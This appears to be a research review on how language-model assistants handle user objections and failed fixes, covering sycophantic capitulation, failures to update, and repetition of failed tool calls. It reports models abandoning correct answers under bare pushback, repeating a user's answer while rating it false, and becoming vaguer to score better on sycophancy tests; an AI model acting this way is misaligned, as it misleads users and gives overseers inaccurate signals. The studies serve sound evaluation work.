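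*AGM-Bench* found that, over a series of revisions, the same seven models both kept information that the user had retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. So, at least in that generation of models, being better at single revisions didn't guarantee that a model could cope with a long troubleshooting session.

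*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains the test closest to troubleshooting. In one task, a model receives readings from a simulated circuit and lists every fault that fits them. In the other, it lists the rules that could explain which triples of numbers get a "yes". The paper calls a wrong list a *failed stay* if it follows a message that adds nothing new, and a *failed update* if it follows a user's correction to earlier evidence. Such a correction can require the model to restore a hypothesis it had ruled out. The model should do the same for the user who never saved the password, because the password becomes more plausible again, even though the driver remains the better guess.

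On the circuit task, Qwen3.5-9B had a failed-stay rate of 43.2 per cent and a failed-update rate of 62.7 per cent. The scoring is harsh, since one error in three attempts counts as a failure. Detailed instructions, including one to reconsider candidates when the user had corrected the evidence against them, slightly raised both rates. In a smaller trial on the number task, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus had error rates between 20 and 46.7 per cent, but those conversations also contained irrelevant remarks meant to mislead, so some of the errors may not be due to poor revision.

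Xu and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for how much their list overlapped with the correct one. Training Qwen3.5-9B on the number task alone reduced its failed-stay and failed-update rates on circuits to 20.0 and 21.4 per cent. This is much better transfer than Park and colleagues obtained. One likely reason is that the number and circuit tasks both require checking every hypothesis against the remaining evidence, whereas choosing a candidate by score has little in common with solving a logic problem.

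## Giving way to objections that bring no evidence

A user may also object without reporting a new attempt or retracting an earlier report. Suppose the password attempt and the hotspot test have both failed, the assistant has concluded that the driver is faulty, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right." The assistant would be capitulating if it dropped its diagnosis, because the evidence hasn't changed. It should keep the faulty driver as its best guess and perhaps ask why the user doubts it.

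Most research on capitulation uses the term *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with what a user believes or wants at the expense of sound judgement. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) describes an early example, the FlipFlop experiment of 2023. Philippe Laban and colleagues found that just asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy.

An objection can express a stance ("that's wrong") and also supply an answer ("it's the router"). Users often combine the two, and according to Tran most earlier experiments did as well, so it is hard to tell which part changed the model's belief.

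### Challenges with and without an answer

To separate them, Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, 200 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. It got 119 right. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways, changing only the user's second message.

| The user's second message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
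| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 | 57% |
| Says the answer is correct and asks again | 8 | 2 | 57% |
| Says the answer is wrong | 71 | 12 | 30% |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | 22% |
| Says the answer is wrong and states a wrong one | 30 | 0 | 45% |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 | 83% |
| Says the answer is wrong and states the right one | 15 | 65 | 85% |

When the user supplied the right answer, the model usually adopted it, whether or not the user also said that its first answer was wrong. After a bare challenge, the model abandoned 60 per cent of its right answers and corrected only 15 per cent of its wrong ones, which halved its accuracy. Tran compares this to added randomness, since the model changes its answer without improving it.

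Oddly, a wrong answer did more damage when stated alone than when it followed an open challenge. This model may defend its answer when explicitly contradicted but treat a plain statement as information. Polite wording made little difference. "I think it's" followed by the right answer repaired errors on 29.5 per cent of all questions, compared with 4.5 per cent for "I think you might be off". In the other models Tran tested, mostly with 3 to 14 billion parameters, supplying the right answer also repaired several times as many errors as asking again.

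Models differ widely in how often they change an answer when a user objects without giving evidence. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that pushback with no content changed 0.8 per cent of usable answers from Gemma 2 9B, 10.7 per cent from Mistral 7B and 38.6 per cent from Llama 3.1 8B.

Results can differ even for one model on one dataset. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) also tested Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, but found that objections overturned only 18.3 per cent of right answers and corrected 19.4 per cent of wrong ones. They averaged over four kinds of objection, including appeals to experts and expressions of distress, and had a language model judge each reply, whereas Tran used string matching. These differences may explain part of the gap, but the two papers don't show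 how much. A capitulation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact wording of the objections and how the replies were scored.

Aamir and Bin Adil also found that in the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, objections overturned right answers at five times the rate they corrected wrong ones. By 7 or 8 billion parameters, the two rates were about equal.

### The 81 errors

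Tran then tried several ways to correct the 81 wrong answers, all of which had remained wrong after one request to answer again. Asking repeatedly had corrected two by the fifth turn and three by the tenth. Starting a new chat corrected none. When Tran let the model reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident, it abstained on 94 per cent of these questions, but also on 62 per cent of those it had been getting right, and every answer it still gave to the 81 questions was wrong. Supplying the right answer corrected between 75 and 95 per cent, depending on the phrasing.

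The new-chat result is less informative than it looks because Tran had the model always choose its most probable next token, so asking the same question again in a new chat was very unlikely to produce a different answer. The bare challenge repaired 12 of these same 81 errors and did better than asking again or starting over, but only by putting correct answers at risk.

Tran repeated the test on four models, including one with 32 billion parameters. Under the planned scoring, no message without an answer in it corrected as many as 15 per cent of the errors, the threshold Tran had set in advance. Tran also inserted sentences from reference documents into the conversation. The best sentence containing the answer corrected 67 to 76 per cent of the errors, while the best sentence without it corrected 2 to 12 per cent. Sentences on the right topic that lacked the answer also overturned 22 to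 70 per cent of the answers that had been right.

### How a failed attempt differs from a bare challenge

Like a bare challenge, a report that a solution "didn't work" gives no alternative. Tran's results suggest that an assistant that treated the two alike would often abandon a sound diagnosis and seldom find a better one. But a failure report is much stronger evidence than a bare challenge.

Tran sent the same challenge after right and wrong answers, so it gave no evidence about whether an answer was right. Real users probably object more often to wrong answers, which would make even a bare objection some evidence of an error. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time and users are twice as likely to object when it is wrong. After an objection, the chance that it was right is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 43 per cent. The answer is now more likely wrong than right, but the other 57 per cent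 is spread over every alternative, so the original answer may still be the best single guess. The model should express less confidence without necessarily switching answers.

In the laptop example, by contrast, a failed attempt was five times as likely if the password was not the cause as if it was. The failure made the driver clearly the most likely cause, so changing the answer was justified.

An assistant also has more alternatives to try when a fix fails. A model that gets a trivia question wrong may not have the right answer, in which case doubting its first one won't help. In troubleshooting, the assistant has often already listed other possible causes, so it can move to the next one without the user naming it. Tran's low repair rates may therefore understate how well models can use a failure report. The models were also small, and in the tests on persistent errors they weren't prompted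 to reason before answering.

The findings are more worrying for reports that include an explanation, such as "Still nothing, so it must be the router." Tran's models readily adopted answers supplied to them. An assistant that did the same would treat both the user's observation that the fix failed and the user's explanation for it as settled.

An experimenter could test the difference by continuing one copy of the conversation with "I don't think it's the password" and another with "I re-entered the password and it's still offline". A coherent assistant should become much less confident that the password is the problem in the second copy than in the first. If its confidence fell equally in both, it would be responding to the user's disagreement and not to the failed attempt.

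### The same claim from different sources

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested newer models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. They kept the option the same but varied whether the sentence attributed it to the user, an unnamed other person, an expert, a textbook or a tool that looks up answers.

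Claims from apparently credible sources moved the models far more often than the user's own opinion did, which suggests that models don't give way mainly to please the user. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The user still had somewhat more influence than an unnamed third party.

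When the user said that the lookup tool had returned an answer, most models followed that answer nearly as often as when they received the tool's output directly. A user who copies an error message into the chat may therefore influence a model almost as much as a harness that retrieves the message automatically, which is sensible if the user has copied it correctly.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether it mattered who would see the answer. In one condition, they told the model that the user would read its reply and might respond. In the other, they told it that only an independent grader would see the reply and that the user could never find out what it was. Both times, they told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. To check that the models had understood who would see the reply,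 the researchers added a second decision whose best choice depended on whether the user would receive it.

The models differed greatly in how often they accepted suggestions at all:

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Half of the questions were ones the model had initially got wrong, and for those the suggestion was correct, so these are not capitulation rates. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly everything. Opus 5 looks far better in the first column alone, but it also turned down most suggestions from credible sources, including correct ones. A model with good judgement would show a much wider gap between the two columns than either model does.

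Instructions against sycophancy had a similar side effect. They mentioned only the user, but they also made models less willing to follow credible sources. This reduction was closely correlated with the reduction in deference to users.

### Approval or excessive updating

The older explanation of sycophancy is that developers train for it by accident. After initial training on text, they usually train a model further on people's ratings of its responses. A 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, summarised by both Tran and Shapira et al., found that people and the models trained to predict their ratings tend to favour responses that agree with the user, so a model trained on such ratings learns to agree. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for a GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025, saying that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the problem.

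Shapira and colleagues propose instead that sycophancy is an excess of a useful behavior. Models have to revise their answers based on the transcript, but they give a user's unsupported claims too much weight. This fits their findings on sources well. It also explains why Tran's model followed a plain statement of a wrong answer more readily than one that came with an open challenge. If the model were trying to placate an unhappy user, it would have followed the challenge more readily.

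The private-grader test counts against the idea that models agree in order to win the reader's approval. But training for approval could still have given models a general habit of deferring to users, whether or not the user is watching. The approval account and the updating account could therefore both be true, with the first explaining where the excess weight came from and the second how it operates now. If comparing models before and after training on ratings showed that the training raised deference to users much more than deference to textbooks, that would support the approval account.

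Other evidence is mixed on whether models give way to please users. If they do, a distressed user should change a model's answers more often than a merely doubtful one. Aamir and Bin Adil compared the two on the same questions and counted the cases where only one of them overturned a right answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was distress in 45 cases and doubt in 19. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was distress in 15 and doubt in 49.

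Tran also asked Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether its own latest answer was true. When the user had got it to replace a right answer with a wrong one, the probability it gave to "true" was 0.85 lower for the new answer than for the old. The model was repeating the user's answer while rating it as probably false, which looks more like going along with the user than being persuaded. This happened on only 30 questions in one small model, but it is hard to explain with the updating account.

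Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights, out of billions, to zero in two open-weight models. They chose weights whose removal should make sycophantic answers less likely while disturbing ordinary answers as little as possible. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers that changed when a user challenged them and insisted on another option fell from 85 to 49 per cent. Performance on unrelated tasks barely changed, and removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

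The altered models were also less influenced by credible sources, even when those sources were correcting a mistake. When Shapira and colleagues selected weights again using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 per cent, so the two behaviours depend on only some of the same weights. A remedy could therefore reduce capitulation without making a model ignore good evidence, though this one didn't.

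Aamir and Bin Adil tried a different intervention. A model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers, one at each layer. They compared these numbers when the model was about to give up a right answer and when it was about to keep it, using the same questions in both cases. The average difference is a *direction* in the model's internal space. Removing it from Qwen2.5-7B cut the share of right answers that the model reversed from 17.8 to 13.0 per cent, which left about three quarters of the capitulation in place. The same procedure had no detectable effect in Llama 3.1 8B, and in models below 7 billion parameters they found no direction that predicted capitulation well enough to be useful.

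### When a justified change counts as sycophancy

A benchmark that treats every change of answer as a failure will penalise models for learning from users. SycEval (Aaron Fanous and colleagues, 2025) has this problem. According to *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), SycEval gives a model a mathematical or medical question, follows the answer with a rebuttal, and counts any change between right and wrong as sycophancy. It labels changes to a right answer "progressive" and reports them separately, but still includes them in the overall rate.

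Pulipaka and colleagues repeated the procedure on 400 questions with GPT-5.6 Luna, using the strongest kind of rebuttal. SycEval's method flagged 93 cases with GPT-4o as the grader and 40 with Gemini 3.8 Flash grading the same answers. The two graders agreed on only 29. The researchers' own judge cleared 20 of the 40 cases Gemini had flagged. When the researchers read those 20, they found that the model had corrected a mistake in nine. In the other eleven, it had kept its original answer but the grader had misread the reply.

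Even the nine corrections may not all be warranted. Pulipaka and colleagues count them as valid because the model replaced a wrong answer with a right one, but the strongest rebuttals include invented citations. A change is warranted if the model rechecked its work and found a mistake, but if it simply accepted the citation, it was right only by luck.

The FIGS benchmark has separate rules for resisting pressure and for updating on evidence. In its running example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The assistant should keep saying that nobody has shown intent if the user says only "I need you to take my side", but it should change its view if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. FIGS has 500 such scenarios. In each one, a model playing the user sends five messages and adapts them to the assistant's replies.

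Eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, gave way to pressure in an average of 33 per cent of the sycophancy scenarios. Nearly all these failures came after the first reply, so a test with a single exchange would have missed them. The rates probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed. None of the eight broke the rule on updating. By contrast, the scoring method of an earlier benchmark, SYCON Bench, counts changes of side against the model, and it recorded such changes in 25 of 55 conversations where the user had supplied valid new evidence.

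An instruction to put accuracy first reduced giving way from 33 to 5 per cent of scenarios, still without any recorded failure to update. This seems to conflict with the trade-off that Shapira and colleagues found, probably because the evidence differed in strength. A verified admission is hard to ignore, while "a textbook gives the answer as C" is only an assertion with a good source. Most failure reports fall between the two in strength, so the same instruction may not be harmless in troubleshooting.

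The instruction also made all eight models fail more often to acknowledge what the user had shared, another behaviour that FIGS scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate on this measure rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. A longer prompt that asked for warmth as well as firmness avoided this increase in the four models tested, although Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned it to their own scoring rules. The assistant can tell the annoyed user from the first example that an hour of failed fixes is frustrating and still recommend reinstalling the driver.

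A model can also score better on sycophancy by giving vaguer answers. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three Chinese models on more than 12,000 questions that they could answer with "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Telling the models to judge independently of the user's belief often reduced agreement with false claims. But it raised overall accuracy only for Qwen-Plus, and in some settings it changed correct answers to "uncertain". A benchmark that counted only wrong answers would have recorded an improvement. In troubleshooting, an assistant might similarly respond to doubt by saying that the fault could be anything, which gives the user nothing to try.

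### Objections to an agent

Giving way can do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot, because the agent acts on what it has conceded. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) points out that a model can carry an unverified concession into later steps. If an agent repairing the laptop agrees without evidence that the driver is fine, it may spend the next ten steps changing the router's settings.

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, measured how often models gave way when the conversation included the kind of feedback that agents receive. Six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. When the user then asked, "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer", the models reversed 4 to 11 per cent of their verdicts. When the user claimed the opposite of the model's verdict, they reversed 15.5 to 34 per cent. Models that reason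 before answering judged the reviews better at first, on average, but weren't clearly more resistant to pressure.

These figures are weak evidence of how today's agents behave. The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old, and they used no tools and took no actions. Their first verdicts were right only 60 per cent of the time, which gave little reason for confidence in those verdicts. The figures are also inconsistent. On average, the claim turned 19.4 per cent of verdicts from right to wrong and 6.1 per cent from wrong to right, which implies a loss of about 13 points in accuracy, but Jittham reports a loss of 6.3.

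An agent with tools can check whether a user's objection is right, which the models in this experiment could not do. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* treats how hard it is to verify a user's claim as one of the conditions that may affect whether a model yields. If the harness can run a connection test in two seconds, the agent can run it instead of choosing between its own diagnosis and the user's doubt.

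### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The February 2025 version included the rule "Don't be sycophantic". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists it among the user-level rules, which rank below platform and developer rules. According to The Decoder, OpenAI asked in the same version for "a firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise".

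A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. When OpenAI released the overly agreeable GPT-4o update two months later, a critic quoted in Fortune (2025) pointed out that the Spec already had a section against sycophancy.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in Anthropic's training of Claude and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. To measure sycophancy in conversations where people had asked for personal guidance, Anthropic used a classifier that checked whether Claude was willing to push back, maintained its positions when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic found sycophancy in 18 per cent of the conversations where the user pushed back and 9 per cent of those where the user didn't. Users also pushed back most often in conversations about relationships,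 where sycophancy was unusually frequent, so the difference may not be due to pushback alone.

Those criteria suit personal advice, where users often challenge the assistant without offering new facts, but they are a poor guide to troubleshooting. An assistant that told the user to re-enter the password for a third time could meet all four by pushing back, speaking frankly and maintaining its position when challenged.

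## Why a failed solution is proposed again

Language models tend to reproduce text that is already in the transcript. When a user reports that a solution failed, its description is still there, which makes the model more likely to propose it again.

### How repeated text reinforces itself

*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) placed the same sentence in a model's context several times and measured how likely the model was to write it again. The probability rose with almost every repetition. In an example from *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), the probability that "A" follows "Answer is" rises from 0.03 to almost 1 as the context fills with the sentence "Answer is A". The effect appeared at every model size tested, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters.

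Uncertainty may also make a model more likely to propose a failed solution again. According to *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), models can fall back on repetition when they are unsure what to write next, and smaller models do so more often. An assistant is probably unsure in this way when its first idea has just failed.

Copying is often useful, since an assistant has to reuse details such as the name of the user's router and the settings it has already mentioned. In these experiments, nothing in the context indicated that the repeated sentence was wrong. A failure report does indicate this, so it should make repetition less likely.

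### Copying against meaning

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured which pull was stronger in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In the main test, the models used twelve tools in a simulated office, with calls such as `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`. Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones, such as by renaming an argument or misformatting a date, so every model faced the same kinds of mistake.

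Let C be the transcript before the attempt, a the call that fails, and e the error message. P(a | C) is the probability that the model writes a after reading C. The *corrective gain* of recording the failure is

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, e)

If the error message does its job, the failed call becomes less likely and G is positive. To find out why it might not, Gumaan also used a neutral reply, n, which acknowledges the call without reporting whether it worked. This splits the change into two terms:

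- Copying: log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C)
- Meaning: log P(a | C, a, e) − log P(a | C, a, n)

The copying term is the effect of including the call in the transcript, and the meaning term is the further effect of marking it as failed. The two terms sum to −G.

For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, adding the call and a neutral reply raised the call's log-probability by 11.67. Replacing the neutral reply with the error message raised it by another 2.24, for a total of 13.91 (G = −13.91). Averaged over the tokens of a typical call, this increase makes each token about twice as likely.

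G was negative for all six models, and copying accounted for 83 per cent of the effect on average. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the failed call's average share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

| Model | Parameters | Copying term | Meaning term | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
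| SmolLM2 | 135M | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| SmolLM2 | 360M | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2B | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7B | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

The averages don't show how much the models differed. If the models had always chosen their most probable token, they would have reproduced the failed call exactly in 19 per cent of cases, nearly all of them from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 had none. The correct call also became more likely, because it usually differs from the failed one by a single argument, but the increase was much smaller than for the failed call.

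Gumaan's conclusion that the problem lies in the harness is well supported, but the further claim that it does not lie in the model's understanding of error messages is doubtful. If a model made good use of an error message, its meaning term would be negative and large enough to cancel the copying. In these tests the term was slightly positive, perhaps because an error message repeats the names of the tool and the argument. Five of the six models were, if anything, more likely to repeat the call after a message that it had failed than after a message that it had succeeded, so they seem to have copied heavily and made very little use of the error.

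The models did slightly better in a second test, on repairing short Python programs. For the 360-million-parameter model, for example, a real Python error message lowered the log-probability of the failed program by 0.67. But having the program in the transcript had raised it by 71.

### Other ways to record a failure

Gumaan tried cutting the error message to a bare category name and expanding it with a hint that named the right argument, but neither clearly changed how often the model repeated the failed call. Repetition became somewhat more likely when the message quoted the failed call, as Python's error messages often do. It also became more likely as the same call kept failing, which suggests that a loop gets harder to escape with each attempt.

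Removing the failed call from the transcript worked much better. Gumaan had the harness replace it with a short description, such as a note that find_contact had failed because "an argument name was not recognised". This removed 76 per cent of the effect. A note reading only "attempt 1 failed" worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call, and the diagnosis added little.

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 tasks on its own, with up to six steps each. The model always output its most probable token.

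| What the harness did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept both and added an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Kept both but blocked the call from recurring | 42% | 8% | 12% |
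| Used the description and the block | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failed step led to the most repetition. It restores the transcript that led to the mistake, so a model that always picks the most probable token will make the mistake again. For the same reason, Tran's new chats corrected none of the persistent trivia errors. A retry could turn out differently if the model chose tokens with some randomness. This explanation does not cover fresh starts in longer tasks.

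When the model has written all but the last token of a call that has already failed, the block prevents it from writing that last token. This cut exact repeats from 31 to 8 per cent but solved no additional tasks. In one task, the unblocked model wrote the same failing write_file call five times in a row. With the block, it kept the call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Gumaan also ran a count that ignores the order of arguments, to catch disguised repeats, but a call with an added argument still counts as new. The 8 per cent therefore underestimates how often the model tried the same thing again.

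By contrast, the model solved four more tasks when told not to repeat itself, but the fall in repetition was well within the margin of error. In the earlier test, the instruction had not made the failed call any less likely. Gumaan offers no firm explanation, and the pattern may be largely chance, since the test covered only 24 tasks and one very small model. The model also had problems other than repetition. In 18 per cent of its actions, it wrote ordinary prose where the harness required a call.

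In the laptop case, a harness could replace the assistant's password instructions with a note that the first attempt had failed. The assistant would then have less to copy, but it would also lose information it might need. If the user typed the letter O instead of a zero, the assistant would need the exact text of the attempt to spot the mistake. Gumaan expects such descriptions to do the most harm when the fault lies in a specific value.

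### What to expect of larger models

Within the SmolLM2 family, the copying term shrank as the models grew, from 21.7 to 16.1 to 11.7, while the meaning term stayed between 2.2 and 2.5. The larger models copied less but were no better at using the error. A straight line fitted to all six models reaches G = 0 at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan reports the figure mainly to warn against relying on it. We can't tell from Gumaan's study whether a current frontier model becomes more or less likely to repeat a call after seeing it fail.

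*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Greater size did not prevent this, but reasoning before answering did. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the transcript was wrong. The study counted errors of any kind, though, so it doesn't show how often a model repeated the same error.

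Reasoning did not prevent repetition in tests by Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* They had models answer questions by calling search and database tools, and counted the tasks in which a model made the same call with the same arguments more than once. On questions that combined several searches of Wikipedia, the two reasoning models repeated calls most often when they planned one step at a time. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 45.5 per cent of tasks and GPT-5 mini in 39.5 per cent. GPT-4.1 mini and the much larger Qwen3-235B each repeated calls in less than 1 per cent of tasks.

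In one task, Gemini 3 Flash had to find out whether the director John Schlesinger was also a writer and producer. It reworded its search twice after failures, then repeated the third version unchanged. Otani and colleagues describe a set-up in which the model chose each step from the earlier calls and results, without the reasoning behind those calls. This may explain the repetition, because the model may have had to work out its plan afresh every time and arrived at the same search. The rates fell to about 6 per cent for both models when they planned all the remaining steps together and made a new plan only after a failure.

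A wrong answer in the transcript can worsen the performance of even quite strong models when nobody comments on it. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the transcript as the assistant's own and had the user ask the same question again. Across models including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performance fell by up to 38 per cent in mathematics and 40 per cent in coding, and it generally fell further when the same mistake appeared more often. This is close to Gumaan's copying term, because the transcript contains the answer but no verdict on it. A model might also treat its own repeated answer as evidence that the answer is right, and the experiment doesn't separate that from copying.

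Copying alone does not explain at least one result with newer models. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had just saved a wrong value and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. In some runs they rewrote the transcript so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value. This lowered the share of remaining items the models got right from 50 to 44 per cent, whereas it should have helped if they mainly copied what they saw. A truthful note that gave the correct value and left the error visible raised the share to 66 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for a note with no useful content. The rewrite and the truthful note differed in several ways, including who seemed to be speaking, but the models still made good use of a correction when the failed attempt was visible.

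Large models therefore probably still tend to copy, but they can make much better use of an explanation of what went wrong. Gumaan measured copying in models that could barely use such an explanation.

### Ten rounds of good advice

A user who writes "still nothing" gives the assistant very little information. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, respond to nearly ideal feedback. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the correct answer, which it could see, sometimes along with a full solution. The tested model then tried again, for up to ten rounds.

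All the models improved, mostly in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 per cent short on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 per cent short on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

The clearest sign of repetition came from multiple-choice questions. On a question with four options, a model that never repeated a rejected one would reach the right answer by its fourth attempt, even if it was only guessing. But the models in *Feedback Friction* often repeated one or two wrong options for several rounds.

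OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds. Depending on the dataset, it attributed between 63 and 100 per cent of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. These percentages don't measure how often Claude repeated a failed answer, because the first category would also include new mistakes it made while trying to follow the feedback.

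The researchers tried two remedies on the Llama 4 models. First, they raised the *temperature* slightly in each round, which made the choice of tokens more random. The answers became more varied but were seldom right. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) found something similar in agents built on diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. Lower temperatures usually led to more repeated actions, but in some settings the agent that repeated less also succeeded less.

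The second remedy worked better. The model produced 25 answers in each round, and the program discarded any that had already proved wrong, then picked one of the rest at random. This resembles Gumaan's block, but it applies to the final answer, so a model could not get round it by rewording the same answer. Accuracy rose but still fell short of the target.

*Feedback Friction* also tested possible causes and ruled out most of them. Models were no more resistant to feedback when they were initially confident, when the question concerned a well-known subject, or when the problem needed more steps. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions themselves did not explain the resistance either.

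Those models date from early 2025 or before. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models, with a teacher that could see the solution. Larger models gained more from the feedback. GPT-5 gained more than Gemini 2.5 Pro even on a set of problems where the two started almost level. All four models still failed to solve many problems.

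Klissarov and colleagues give an example of a model repeating its answer after precise advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to describe how the solution to an equation behaves far from the origin, and its answer rested on a false assumption that the solution becomes small. The teacher pointed to that step. The model discussed the point, wrote that it would "stick with my answer", and gave the same answer again. After a second, more detailed hint, it gave that answer a third time without any reasoning. The researchers reduced this kind of behaviour by training a model on such exchanges.

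A failure report also helps more when it is specific. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted errors in responses and measured how often Gemini 3 Flash fixed them. It fixed 81.7 per cent with no feedback, 84.9 per cent after a blunt reply such as "Wrong.", and 90.9 per cent after a remark that pointed to the error without correcting it. In one of the four categories, the blunt reply did more harm than good. A planted error may be easier to find than one the model made itself, but the order of the three rates supports asking the user with the broken laptop what the screen shows.

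### Does repetition cause the failure?

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing short texts to requirements that a program can check, such as an exact word count or a list of words to include. After each draft, the program gave the model a complete and correct list of what was still wrong, and the model had eight chances to revise. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0 per cent. The average across all 19 models was 55.5 per cent, and the lowest score was 17.4 per cent, for Qwen3 1.7B.

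In most failed runs, the model repeated an earlier draft character for character. This happened in 85 per cent of failures on tasks with an exact length, 79 per cent on tasks about particular words, and 90 per cent on tasks that combined rules about sentences. Many of these runs ended with the same draft three times in a row. Others cycled through a few drafts, much as an assistant that uses natural revision alternates between the driver and the password. These figures cover only failed runs, so the strongest models, which had very few failures, contributed little to them.

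For the exact-length tasks, *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* compares runs that were still unsuccessful after four revisions by how much repetition they contained. The estimated odds of later success for a run in which every draft so far had been a repeat were about 5 per cent of those for a run with no repeats, after adjusting for how far the current draft was from the target and how the model had been revising. But a task that is too hard for a model can lead to both repetition and failure, and the adjustments may not fully account for this. The paper therefore treats repetition as a warning sign and does not claim that it causes failure.

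An experiment in the same paper supports this caution. When runs began to repeat, the researchers deleted the earlier drafts and feedback but kept the current draft and the list of its errors. This made Llama 3.1 8B 42 percentage points more likely to write something new in its next draft, and GLM-4 9B 49 points more likely. The success rate rose by only 10.8 points for Llama, to 21.7 per cent, and by 5 points for GLM, to 8.3 per cent. If repetition had been the main obstacle, many more runs should have succeeded once it stopped. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made the next draft less likely to be new.

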